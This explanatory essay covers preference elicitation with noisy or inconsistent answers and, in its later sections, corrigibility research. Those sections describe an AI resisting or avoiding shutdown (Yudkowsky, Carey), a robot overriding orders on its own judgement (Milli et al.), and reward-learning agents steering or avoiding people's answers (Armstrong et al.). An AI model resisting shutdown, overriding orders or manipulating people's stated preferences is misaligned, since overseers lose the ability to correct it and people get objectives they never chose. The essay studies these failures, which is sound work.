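An answer can rule out a candidate objective only if nobody with that objective would ever give that answer. But people misread questions, press the wrong button and change their minds, so any guest could give any answer. An assistant that allows for this can never remove a candidate. In the dinner example, minimax regret then stays at 4 whatever the guest replies, so every question has a worst-case value of zero. If the assistant instead treats every answer as correct, one slip by an allergic guest rules out the allergy, as in the first section, and the assistant calculates a regret of 2 when the real regret is 8.

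Later questions may never expose the mistake. The three remaining candidates all rank both peanut dishes above rice, so the assistant has no reason to ask about rice again. The current-solution strategy, for instance, would next compare noodles with curry. Adam and Destercke (2021), in *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret*, note that this strategy always leaves at least one candidate. A system that trusts every answer therefore never runs into a contradiction. In their simulations, the system's real regret could rise even though its calculated regret fell with every answer.

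### A fixed error rate

The simplest remedy is to assume that people answer wrongly at some constant rate. Suppose each guest gives the wrong answer to question Y ("Noodles or plain rice?") one time in ten. The assistant hears "noodles" with probability 3/4 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.1 = 0.7, and the allergy then keeps a probability of 0.025/0.7, or 3.6%. After "rice", the allergy has a probability of 75%. Noodles average 8.68 in the first case and rice averages 7.5 in the second, so

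EVOI(Y) = 0.7 × 8.68 + 0.3 × 7.5 − 6.75 ≈ 1.575,

compared with 2.0 for truthful guests. With an error rate of e, the value is 2 − 4.25e, so Y becomes worthless when guests are wrong about 47% of the time.

After a single question, this assistant orders what the trusting one would, but later answers can still change its choice. If it asks Y three times and goes with the majority, it errs only when at least two answers are wrong, with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. That raises the value from 1.575 to 1.88, a small gain for two more questions. It can skip the third question when the first two answers agree, which reduces the average to 2.18 questions.

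An assistant that chooses one question at a time won't do this. After "noodles", a contrary answer would only bring the probability of an allergy back to 25%, where noodles are still the best order, so repeating the question once has no value. After "rice", repeating the question is worth 0.075 points, because a contrary answer would switch the order back to noodles. So the assistant may double-check "rice", the harmless answer, but never "noodles", the dangerous one. If it looked two questions ahead, it would value checking "noodles" at 0.2 points.

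All of this assumes that the mistakes are independent. A guest who doesn't know that the noodles contain peanuts will give the same wrong answer three times, and the assistant would learn more by asking about allergies.

The assumed error rate can also be wrong. If guests actually err 30% of the time, the assistant still expects to gain 1.575 points from Y but gains only 0.725 on average. If asking deducts 1 point, the assistant therefore asks even though doing so lowers its score on average. It also estimates a 3.6% chance of an allergy after the answer "noodles", when the true figure is 12.5%.

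### Mistakes that depend on what is at stake

People presumably confuse two similar dishes more often than a good dish and a dangerous one. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes random utility models, which assume that people choose according to a noisy version of their true utility. The models differ in how the noise is distributed, and one distribution gives the logistic model from earlier sections.

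With γ = 2/3, the logistic model also produces an average error rate of 10% for question Y, but the rate varies by type of guest. The curry lover, for whom noodles are only 2 points better than rice, errs 21% of the time, the noodle lover 6%, and the allergic guest 0.5%. After the answer "noodles", the probability of the allergy is therefore 0.2%, about a nineteenth of what it is under the constant error rate. With normally distributed noise of the same spread, the allergic guest would err less than 0.2% of the time.

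Which model is right depends on why people make mistakes. If they struggle to weigh two dishes against each other, they will make fewer mistakes when one dish is much better. If they press the wrong button, they are just as likely to do so when one dish is much better, and the logistic model greatly underestimates the chance of a mistake in those cases.

Suppose an allergic guest answers wrongly once and then correctly twice, so the assistant hears "noodles, rice, rice". With the constant rate, the two correct answers outweigh the wrong one, the probability of the allergy rises to 75%, and the assistant orders rice. With the logistic model, the probability is 8.6%. Under this model, contradictory answers suggest that the guest finds the two dishes about equally good, which fits the curry lover best. The assistant therefore orders curry, which also contains peanuts. It would switch to rice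 only after a third correct answer.

The opposite error is milder here. If guests follow the logistic model but the assistant assumes a constant rate, it puts the probability of the allergy at 75% after a single "rice", instead of the correct 72%. A system can also combine the models. If the assistant uses the logistic model but allows a 10% chance that the guest answers completely at random, the probability of the allergy after "noodles, rice, rice" is about 40%, which is enough for the assistant to order rice.

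### Limiting the number or the size of the mistakes

A system without probabilities can instead assume that the person makes at most a certain number of mistakes. According to Vayanos and colleagues, Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013) take this approach. With a limit of one wrong answer, the assistant keeps every candidate that contradicts at most one answer. It keeps the allergy candidate after the first "noodles" and rules it out only after a second. If the guest says "rice" both times after that first mistake, the assistant rules out the other three candidates instead.

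No first answer can remove a candidate under this rule, so every first question has a worst-case value of zero, and the assistant needs another way to choose it. The limit also has to be higher for longer conversations. Someone who answers ten questions and errs 10% of the time has a 26% chance of making more than one mistake and a 7% chance of making more than two.

Vayanos and colleagues limit the total size of the mistakes. When the person prefers option x to option y, their method requires only that

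w·(x − y) ≥ −ε,

where ε is the slack for that answer, and the slack for all the answers together may not exceed a budget Γ. To keep the allergy after "noodles", the assistant needs a slack of 8, because rice is worth 8 points more than noodles to an allergic guest. With any smaller budget, the allergy drops out at once.

They derive the budget from random shocks to the utility of each option. If the shocks are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then

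Γ = 2σ√K × erf⁻¹(2p − 1),

where K is the number of questions, p is the desired probability that the budget is large enough, and erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function for normal distributions. With shocks of 1 point and p = 90%, the dinner assistant gets a budget of 1.8 for one question and 5.7 for ten. To keep the allergy after a single mistake, it would have to assume shocks of 4.4 points on a scale of 10.

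Vayanos and colleagues see this as an advantage over limiting the number of mistakes. Their method excludes unlikely mistakes, so it is less conservative and allows for a wrong answer only when the person's preference between the options is slight. It also avoids the enormous number of regions that can result from a third approach, which keeps one region of weights for each possible combination of right and wrong answers.

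In the dinner example, though, the slack has the opposite of its intended effect. With a budget of 4, the assistant treats "noodles" as fully reliable but learns nothing from "rice", because even a noodle lover could say "rice" with a slack of 4. After "noodles, rice, rice", the noodle lover needs a slack of 8, the guest who likes both peanut dishes needs 6, the curry lover needs 4 and the allergic guest needs 8. Only the curry lover is within the budget, so the assistant orders curry with a calculated regret of zero.

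### Degrees of possibility

In Adam and Destercke's method, an answer can lower the possibility of some candidates without removing them. The person or the system's designer gives each answer a confidence α between 0 and 1. Candidates that agree with the answer keep a possibility of 1, and the rest drop to 1 − α. At α = 1, the answer removes the candidates that disagree with it, and at α = 0 it has no effect. To combine answers, the system either takes the lowest possibility each candidate has received or multiplies that candidate's possibilities together.

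With α = 0.9, "noodles" leaves the allergy with a possibility of 0.1. The assistant then calculates the maximum regret of each dish twice, once for the fully possible candidates and once for all of them, and weights the results by 0.9 and 0.1:

- Noodles: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.6
- Rice: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 4 = 4

This assistant orders noodles, but at a regret of 2.6 instead of the trusting assistant's 2. If its confidence in the answer were below 2/3, it would order rice. The figure of 2.6 is an upper limit on the average loss, provided that the chance that the answer misled the assistant is at most 10%. This particular guest can still lose up to 8.

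The method has another advantage when answers conflict. If the guest says "noodles" and then "rice", a Bayesian assistant with a constant error rate returns to its original 25%, as if it had asked nothing. Adam and Destercke object that scaling the probabilities to add up to 1 hides the conflict. Possibilities need no scaling, so all four candidates now stand at 0.1, and the gap between the highest possibility and 1 measures the inconsistency. (A Bayesian system could notice the conflict too, if it kept track of how improbable it had found the answers.)

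| Method | Allergy after "noodles" | Order | Allergy after "noodles, rice, rice" | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trust | Ruled out | Noodles | No candidate left | – |
| Constant 10% error rate | 3.6% | Noodles | 75% | Rice |
| Logistic model, 10% on average | 0.2% | Noodles | 8.6% | Curry |
| At most one wrong answer | Possible | Rice | Certain | Rice |
| Slack budget of 4 | Ruled out | Noodles | Ruled out | Curry |
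| Slack budget of 8 | Possible | Rice | Possible | Rice |
| Possibilities, α = 0.9 | Possibility of 0.1 | Noodles | Contradiction detected | Rice |

The table shows noodles where noodles and curry tie. The methods that order rice after one answer also order it for the three in four guests who answered correctly, until they ask more questions.

Possibilistic elicitation does not guarantee that the assistant returns to the important question. To choose its next question, the assistant compares the current dish with the rival that could beat it by the most, using the same weights as before. Curry could beat noodles by 2 points, while rice scores only 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 8 = −1, so the assistant asks about curry instead of the allergy.

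Adam and Destercke tested the method in 200 simulations, each with 30 options described by four criteria. The simulated users answered correctly 70% of the time and at random otherwise, so about 15% of their answers were wrong. Each simulation ended after 15 questions, or earlier if the system found an inconsistency or the regret reached zero.

| Confidence α | Average real regret |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.043 |
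| 0.7 | 0.044 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 |
| 1 (full trust) | 0.105 |

The system sometimes detected an inconsistency as early as the third question. Some of the improvement probably comes from stopping at that point, which the trusting version could not do. With users who never erred, low confidence in their answers only slowed the system down.

### Repairing the answers

Once a system has found a contradiction, it would like to know which answer to discard. Adam and Destercke (2023), in *Handling Inconsistent Preferences Using Possibilities and Information Fusion*, compared several repairs by how much worse the recommended option was than the user's favourite:

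| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Full trust | 0.125 |
| Possibilities, no repair | 0.037 |
| Naive correction | 0.233 |
| Assuming at least a given number of answers are right | 0.130 |
| Consistent subset of answers, chosen by a heuristic | 0.046 |
| Best consistent subset of answers | 0.007 |

The naive correction did nearly twice as badly as trusting every answer. The fourth method, which amounts to a limit on the number of wrong answers, did no better than trusting every answer. The last method shows how much a perfect repair could gain, but choosing the best subset presumably requires knowing what the user really wants. Repairing the contradiction with the heuristic was slightly worse than leaving it alone.

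Repairs can still help decide what to ask next. According to SIPTA, the Society for Imprecise Probabilities, repairs can indicate which answers are wrong, or at least the minimum number of wrong ones. Destercke (2026) adds that a system could use inconsistencies to start a critical dialogue with the user. After "noodles, rice", one answer must be wrong, but the dinner assistant can't tell which, and the obvious way to find out is to ask the guest.

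A contradiction may come from a user's mistake or from the system assuming the wrong form of utility function. In the 2021 simulations, inconsistency rose clearly when users answered at random or cared mainly about an option's weakest criterion, while the system assumed a weighted sum. Inconsistency took longer to appear when the true function was close to a weighted sum. In 2023, Adam and Destercke tried switching to the right form after detecting a conflict. When both forms had the same number of unknowns, the average loss fell from 0.103 to 0.006. When the right form was more complex, the loss fell only from 0.095 to 0.068, perhaps because there were too many new unknowns to estimate. They say that telling the two causes apart is difficult and still needs work.

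### Good questions can attract bad answers

A system that chooses its questions well soon reaches the ones that people find hardest. Suppose noodles are worth 6.2 points to the guest, and the assistant starts with a range from 0 to 10 and always asks about the midpoint of the remaining range. It asks whether noodles are worth at least 5, then 7.5, then 6.25. Under the logistic model with γ = 2, the guest answers the first question wrongly about 8% of the time and the second about 7%. The guest answers the third wrongly about 48% of the time, because 6.2 and 6.25 are nearly the same.

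This kind of mistake does little damage on its own. A wrong "yes" to the third question leaves a range from 6.25 to 7.5, which misses the truth by 0.05 points. A small slack budget would correct it, so the method of Vayanos and colleagues suits such errors much better than it suits the allergic guest's slip.

Near-ties do more harm when the system treats answers as more reliable than they are. The second term of information gain is meant to prevent this by penalising hard questions, but it is calculated from the answer model. If that model has a constant error rate of 10%, the term subtracts 0.47 bits from every question on which all the candidates have a preference, however slight, so the system again favours questions that split the candidates evenly.

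Suppose the kitchen offers thick and thin noodles. Two of the four candidates prefer thick by a tenth of a point, and the other two prefer thin by the same amount. With the constant rate, asking about thickness appears to gain 0.53 bits, more than the 0.41 bits from question Y. Under the logistic model with γ = 2/3, guests choose almost at random and the question gains less than 0.001 bits.

The assistant would waste a question and draw a false conclusion from the answer. If the allergic guest and the noodle lover are the two candidates who prefer thick noodles, the answer "thin" lowers the assistant's estimate of the probability of an allergy from 25% to 5%, even though the answer was effectively random.

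### When an answer makes a system less certain

Since nobody knows the exact error rate, a careful designer might give the system a range of rates and have it guard against the worst one, but this can backfire. Suppose the dinner guest speaks another language and answers the assistant's question about allergies with a gesture that may mean yes or no. The assistant is sure that the probability of an allergy is 25%, but knows only that it will read the gesture correctly between 40% and 90% of the time.

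If q is the accuracy and the gesture looks like "no", the probability of an allergy becomes

0.25(1 − q) / [0.25(1 − q) + 0.75q].

Suppose an assistant gives a candidate objective a 25% probability and asks the person whether it is correct. The person replies with a gesture, which the assistant reads with an accuracy somewhere between 40% and 90%. If the gesture looks like "no", the probability lies between 3.6% and 33%. If it looks like "yes", the probability lies between 18% and 75%. Either reply replaces the exact 25% with a range that contains it, which statisticians call dilation.

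The wider range changes which dish the assistant orders. Before asking, it can order noodles with an average value of 6.75. If the guest answers "no", apparently saying they have no allergy, noodles could average as little as 6.0, while rice averages at least 6.07, so an assistant that picks the dish with the best guaranteed average switches to rice. It also orders rice after a "yes", with a guaranteed average of 6.36, so either answer lowers the guarantee.

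Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that this conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth acquiring before a final decision. The result still holds for each accuracy separately. The conflict arises because the assistant updates under every accuracy at once and then chooses the dish with the best worst case. If the assistant had decided in advance to order noodles whatever the guest replied, it would have kept its average of 6.75.

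Dilation disappears in this example if the assistant is known to read the gesture correctly at least half the time. A "no" then leaves the probability between 3.6% and 25%, and a "yes" leaves it between 25% and 75%. The designer needs to know only that the answers are no worse than chance in this case, not their precise error rate.

### Tests with real people

Simulated users make whatever mistakes the experimenter programs, so only real people can show whether an answer model is adequate. Marketing researchers have run such tests for some time. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) lists studies with 330 participants on laptop bags, 2,255 on wine and 354 on an executive education programme. In a study of a regret-based system, 40 people rated 100 apartments, so the researchers could compare the system's suggestions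 with each person's own list.

Johnston and colleagues tested the online method of Vayanos and colleagues, which picks each question to raise the guaranteed utility of its recommendation. They applied it to how a hospital should allocate scarce critical care beds among COVID-19 patients. They generated 25 policies that ranked patients by age and days spent waiting, and simulated the results with British data from April to July 2020. The system described each policy by 16 attributes, including the life-years saved and each age group's chances of surviving and of getting a bed. Participants saw only 14, because the other two, which measured inequality between age groups, were hard to interpret.

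The researchers recruited 250 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to imagine working in a hospital in May 2020. Each participant answered ten questions chosen by the method and ten random ones, with three short puzzles in between to clear their memory. Half started with the random questions. In every question, the participant compared two policies and could call them equally good. The system then used the same cautious rule to work out one recommendation from each set of ten answers, and the participant chose between the two recommendations in a final question.

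To avoid delays, Johnston and colleagues calculated the method's questions in advance for every possible series of answers, almost 30,000 in all. They also had to choose the size of the random shocks in the slack formula. Nobody can check this number without knowing people's true utilities, so they used a larger value than in the earlier simulations, which risked making the method too conservative.

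The analysis included 193 participants after 57 were removed, mostly because of repeated, careless or very fast responses. In the final question, 94 preferred the policy based on the method's questions, 61 preferred the one based on random questions, and 38 considered the two equal. The headline figure of 21% is the difference between 94 and 61 as a share of the 155 people who had a preference. Of those 155, 61% preferred the policy based on the method's questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. The guaranteed utility averaged 0.60 with the method's questions and 0.52 with random ones.

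Of the 193 people, 128 gave a unique series of answers to the method's questions. People evidently wanted different things, so a single policy would not have suited them all.

The study gives little evidence of how often people answer wrongly, because Johnston and colleagues don't report how often participants contradicted themselves. The closest thing to a consistency check came when both sets of answers led to the same policy, so the final question compared that policy with itself. They excluded anyone who said they preferred one of the two identical policies. This is reasonable for a study of preferences, but it removes some of the people whose answers would cause problems in practice.

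The answers may have been fairly noisy. Participants took 6.5 minutes on average for the whole questionnaire, which leaves less than 20 seconds for each comparison of two policies on 14 measures. About half worked in healthcare, and the rest may have lacked the knowledge to judge, as Johnston and colleagues acknowledge. The method therefore kept its lead with answers of realistic quality, but the experiment can't separate the benefit of the method's slack budget from that of its questions, because both recommendations used the same budget.

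Random questions were also a fairly weak baseline. Johnston and colleagues call them the next best method in the earlier simulations, which is roughly true when methods are judged by guaranteed utility. But the ellipsoidal method was far better than random questions at finding options that the simulated users ranked highly, and after ten answers it was slightly ahead of the method of Vayanos and colleagues. Testing the ellipsoidal method against theirs with real people would be more informative.

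## When to stop asking, and objectives missing from the set

An elicitation system has to stop asking at some point, even if every answer is correct. It can stop when its worst-case loss is small enough, or when no further question would help enough to justify asking it. Both rules depend on the candidate set, so they can fail badly if the person's true objective was never in it.

### Two rules for stopping

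Under the regret rule from the first section, the system stops asking once minimax regret falls to a set tolerance. Under the cost rule, it stops once no question or series of questions would improve the decision by more than the penalty for asking.

Suppose the dinner guest has answered "noodles" to question Y ("Noodles or plain rice?"), which leaves u1, u2 and u3. Minimax regret is now 2, so an assistant with a tolerance of 2 orders immediately, while one with a tolerance of 1 asks "Noodles or curry?" That question would raise the dinner's average value from 9 to 9.67. An assistant that instead weighs this gain against a deduction for asking would ask only if the deduction were less than 0.67 points.

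The rules differ most when a disaster is possible but unlikely. If the chance of an allergy is 1% and each question deducts a point, an assistant using the cost rule orders noodles or curry without asking. An assistant using the regret rule, with any tolerance below 4, keeps asking however small that chance is. An assistant using the cost rule also has to count what later questions could add, as in Boutilier's example with the ring of outcomes.

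Finding a good choice usually takes fewer questions than proving that it is good. If the guest is a noodle lover and the assistant orders noodles after a single question, the order is already perfect. But the assistant can prove only that it will lose at most 2 points, and needs another question to reduce that limit to zero. In Regan and Boutilier's random problems, the system also had a near-optimal policy well before it could prove it. They note that a system asking about the midpoint of the widest range needs minimax regret only to decide when to stop. It can save time by calculating minimax regret only after every few answers, at the risk of asking a few unnecessary questions.

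Proving that a solution is optimal can also take too many questions. *RIGA* (Benabbou, Leroy and Lust, 2023) compares two ways of finding a good solution when there are too many to list, such as routes through hundreds of cities. An earlier, exact method stops only when it can guarantee that its solution is optimal or nearly so, but the number of questions may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The paper's own method asks a manageable number of questions, at most 25 for routes through 300 cities judged on seven criteria, but its solution comes without that guarantee.

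### When the true objective is missing

A bound on maximum regret holds only for the reward functions in the candidate set. If the person's true reward function is outside the set, even a policy with a small maximum regret can have arbitrarily large regret under it.

Suppose the guest loves curry, finds plain rice dull and can't eat wheat, which is in the noodles. Curry is worth 10 to this guest, rice 2 and noodles 0. None of the four candidates matches these values, but the curry lover (u2) is a good approximation, because an assistant that used u2 would order the right dish.

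The assistant asks question Y, and the guest truthfully answers "rice". This removes u2 along with u1 and u3, leaving only the guest with a peanut allergy (u4). Minimax regret falls to 0 and no further question has any value, so under either rule the assistant stops and orders rice, with a calculated loss of 0 and a real loss of 8. The answer to "Curry or plain rice?" would have contradicted the last candidate, but the assistant had no reason to ask.

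Assigning probabilities to the candidates doesn't help when the right objective is missing from the set, because an objective that starts at zero probability stays there whatever the person answers. The probability moves to the candidates that best explain the answers, even if they lead to the wrong decision. In experiments by Mindermann and colleagues, the system that wrongly assumed a linear objective became confident and wrong in this way.

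### Fully updated deference

Some researchers hope that an AI that is unsure of its objective will let people correct it or switch it off, because people know something about the objective that it doesn't. In *Problem of fully updated deference*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the AI loses this reason to defer once it has learned all it expects to learn from people.

He imagines an AI with three possible utility functions and no outcome that is good under all of them. The AI believes people know which one is right and will pursue it fairly well if left alone. It starts to act on its best guess and sees its programmers approach the off switch, which suggests the guess is wrong. If its only alternative is to act on an average of the three functions, it may do better to let them switch it off. But it can also stay on, learn from people which function is right, and then pursue that function more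 effectively than they could.

The dinner assistant faces a similar choice if the guest offers to take over the order. Suppose the guest reads the menu badly and would end up, on average, with a dinner worth 1 point less than the best dish. With the original four candidates equally likely, the assistant has these options:

| Option | Average value of the dinner |
|---|---|
| Order now | 6.75 |
| Let the guest order | 8.25 |
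| Ask questions X and Y, then order | 9.25 |

Handing over the menu is better than guessing, but asking first is better still if the questions themselves reduce the dinner's value only slightly. Once the assistant has its answers, handing over the menu would only lower the dinner's expected value. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that foresees this has a reason to avoid being switched off even before it has learned anything.

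He also considers an AI that could not resolve its uncertainty through any observation. It would collect whatever evidence it could and then act on the average of the remaining utility functions, as if that average were a fixed objective. If it could learn nothing about the right objective from people's behaviour, it would have no reason to defer to them either.

This is harmless when the candidates are right. An assistant that has correctly identified the guest's tastes should order the dinner, because the guest would choose worse. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI certain to learn people's true values would not need to defer, but he wrote in 2017 that every formal proposal for such an AI had quickly failed. The assistant serving the wheat-intolerant guest would calculate that handing over the menu loses a point, but the guest would actually order a dinner worth about 9 instead of 2.

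Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure only about the colour, so it could ask people about colour and never find out that nobody wants the paperclips.

### What happens to obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this with a simulated robot that receives an order at each step. The robot estimates the person's feature weights from all the orders so far, then takes the action that is best under its estimate, even if it differs from the latest order. Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model is correct, a robot using the best estimation method never does worse on average than one that obeys every order, and does better if the person sometimes makes mistakes, because it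 can correct them.

In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. Yudkowsky's argument predicts this behaviour, which benefited the person when the robot's model was correct. When the model left out features that mattered to the person, the robot was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that followed every order. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than necessary, but it still eventually gained as much as it could from acting on its own judgement. The researchers therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

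*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when an error prevents an AI from representing the true objective. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, treats a person and an AI as partners who share a reward function that only the person knows. In Carey's example, the AI can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the AI considers both equally likely. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that makes the AI calculate the risky path's value as 2 + 52θ.

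The faulty AI takes the risky path whatever it learns about θ, because it expects either 2 or 54 points. When θ is 1, it actually loses 50 points. This happens in 5% of cases and lowers the average by 2.5 points, more than the other cases add. A shutdown command doesn't help if the AI can ignore it. The command may reveal that θ is 1, but the faulty AI then expects to gain even more by continuing.

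Carey tried several safeguards:

| Safeguard | What the faulty AI does | Best average result |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown command that the AI can ignore | Ignores it | Negative |
| Shutdown command that the AI must follow | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Same, but the AI can avoid the button | Avoids the button | Negative |
| Large bonus for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does the correct AI | 0 |
| Compensation for shutting down, if avoiding the button costs a little | Shuts down | Positive |
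| Same compensation, if avoiding the button gains a little | Avoids the button | Negative |

Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small, separately checked module that works even if the AI's reward function is wrong. The AI would also need a reason to leave the module in place, and he didn't find a reliable way to provide one. He designed his examples to fail, so they show that one error can defeat the argument from uncertainty, but not how common such errors are.

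### Steering the answers

A system can also gain by influencing what people tell it. Suppose the best dish for a guest who loves noodles is worth 10, and the best dish for a guest with an allergy is worth 8. If the assistant is scored under the objective it infers, it scores higher by concluding that the guest loves noodles. An assistant trained this way might learn to ask "You don't have any allergies, do you?", because some guests with allergies will politely say no.

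Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, described an early version of this problem. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two conditions that limit it. A learning process is unriggable if the system's actions cannot change the average reward function it expects to end up with. If h is what has happened so far, h′ is a complete history and e(h′) is the average reward function that the system holds after h′, then

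Σ over h′ of P(h′ | h, π) × e(h′)

must be the same for every policy π.

The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, which means that facts about the world determine the right objective and the system's actions can only reveal them. If μ stands for a possible state of those facts, then

P(R | h′) = Σ over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h′).

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be manipulated. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that will play white or black depending on a coin toss. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for losing instead of winning. Either way, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. The program chooses to be rewarded for losing because losing on purpose is easier.

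Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever objective the parent names. Becoming a banker earns 10 points under the banker objective, and becoming a doctor earns 1 under the doctor objective. In a small grid world, each step deducts 0.1 points, and an agent that asks nobody weights the two objectives equally. Armstrong and colleagues treat the mother's answer as correct. They compare the ordinary agent with one whose objective is whatever the mother would say, even if it never asks her.

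| What the agent expects the parents to say | What the ordinary agent does | Its own score | Its true score | Comparison agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the banker's money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, although it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
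| They agree, but the agent doesn't know on what | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The process is riggable in the first two cases, unriggable but influenceable in the third, and uninfluenceable in the fourth. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids asking because it predicts that the answer would lower its score. Asking changes how this agent scores the result, so a question can have a negative expected value for it, unlike for an ordinary Bayesian system with a correct model.

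Most of the elicitation methods in the earlier sections treat the person's objective as a fixed fact and each answer as evidence about it, so in theory they are uninfluenceable. In practice, this depends on how the assistant models the person's answers. An assistant that knows how often guests with allergies say no to a leading question about them will give a "no" little weight. But if it interprets the "no" as a reply to a neutral question, the question's wording can change its conclusion.

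Armstrong and colleagues show that using a hypothetical can make any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, the AI is told to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope an hour from now if the AI had never been switched on, rather than the reward that the person actually writes. The AI can still tamper with the envelope, but it gains nothing from this. However, people have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" or "a parent". Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the AI is running. A designer who wants to correct the process later may therefore have to accept some risk of manipulation.

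### Noticing that something is missing

If no candidate explains a person's answers well, the set may be missing that person's objective. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes a robot arm that estimates how well its candidates explain each demonstration or push from a person. When even the best candidate explains the input poorly, the robot learns less from it. Experiments with people supported this approach, but the paper acknowledges that a missing objective can look like a small mistake by the person, especially if the candidate set is large and varied.

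This can easily happen in the dinner example. Suppose the wheat-intolerant guest says "rice rather than noodles" and then "curry rather than rice", and the assistant assumes that one answer in ten is wrong. Each of the four candidates contradicts exactly one of these answers, so each returns to a probability of 25%. The assistant concludes that the guest made an ordinary mistake, and it may order noodles.

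Discarding answers can have the same result. According to Benabbou and colleagues, a method called NEMO-II deletes the oldest answers when no utility function fits every answer. In this example, it would delete "rice rather than noodles", the only answer that counts against the noodles. NEMO-II can also switch from a weighted sum to a more flexible formula that lets criteria reinforce each other, which is a better remedy if the weighted sum was the problem.

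Milli and colleagues have the robot test for missing features before it acts on its own judgement. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether each would be the best choice under some set of weights on its features. Suppose three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on both of the robot's features. No weights make the middle action better than both others, so a person who orders it probably cares about something else. If enough orders fail the check, the robot stays obedient. In simulations, a robot with this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

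Carey objects that the test can also miss an error. Suppose a robot cannot tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. Each time the person orders the good action, the robot counts the order as one it would have chosen itself. It passes the test perfectly and keeps performing the bad action indefinitely, so if the good action is shutting down, it never shuts down.

### Making the set larger

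A designer can add unlikely candidates in advance. Suppose the dinner assistant gives the wheat-intolerant guest a probability of 1% and the other four candidates equal shares of the rest. If the answer to Y is "rice", that probability rises to about 4%. Asking "Curry or plain rice?" is then worth about 0.3 points, so the assistant has a reason to ask the question it skipped before.

The extra candidate makes it much harder for the assistant using minimax regret to stop asking. Before any questions, minimax regret is 8 instead of 4, and after "rice" it stays at 8 instead of falling to 0. Every unusual diet the designer adds could require more questions in the same way, and the set will still leave out the diets that nobody thought of.

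A designer also cannot allow for every possibility. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that nothing can be learned about a person's reward function without some assumption about how the person is irrational. If the assistant allows for guests who always choose the dish they like least, an answer of "rice" could mean that the guest likes rice most or least.

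### Pessimism and a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that prepares for dangers that nobody has described to it. The agent is uncertain about how the world works, including which actions lead to which rewards, and it can let a trusted mentor act in its place. At each step, it does the following:

1. It keeps the most probable models of the world until together they cover more than a chosen share β of the probability, such as 95%.
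2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value among these models.
3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would achieve.
4. If the mentor's result beats the worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero, the mentor acts. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

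Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of handing over falls towards zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any given event. For each event, the agent considers a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. No observation before the event can rule this model out, so its probability relative to the true model stays the same. If β is high enough for the agent to keep the model in step 1, the agent avoids the event or hands over to the mentor.

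The probability that the agent causes the event is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the starting probability of the model that predicts disaster. If w is one in 10,000, limiting the risk to 1% requires a β of 0.999999. This agent also eventually stops asking for help, as Yudkowsky's argument would predict, but it remains cautious about anything unprecedented.

The guarantee has several limitations. The agent takes too much computation to build unless its set of models is very simple, and Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long it takes to match the mentor. They also cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The true model of the world must be in the set, so they make a very broad assumption about which worlds are possible instead of listing known dangers. The agent may also repeat a disaster that has already happened, and it relies on the mentor not to cause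 one.

### Asking and acting together

An assistant doesn't have to finish asking before it starts to act. While it waits for the guest's answer, it could put water on to boil, which it needs for both noodles and rice. Assistance games describe this kind of cooperation. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function, which the assistant doesn't know at first. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which traces the approach to work by Fern, Hadfield-Menell, Shah and their colleagues, argues that these games remove incentives for deception.

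This deals with the steering problem in principle, because the assistant gains nothing by misleading someone whose true reward it shares. But a real assistant has to work from a designer's description of that reward. If the description contains Carey's sign error or omits wheat intolerance, the assistant can still pursue the wrong objective.

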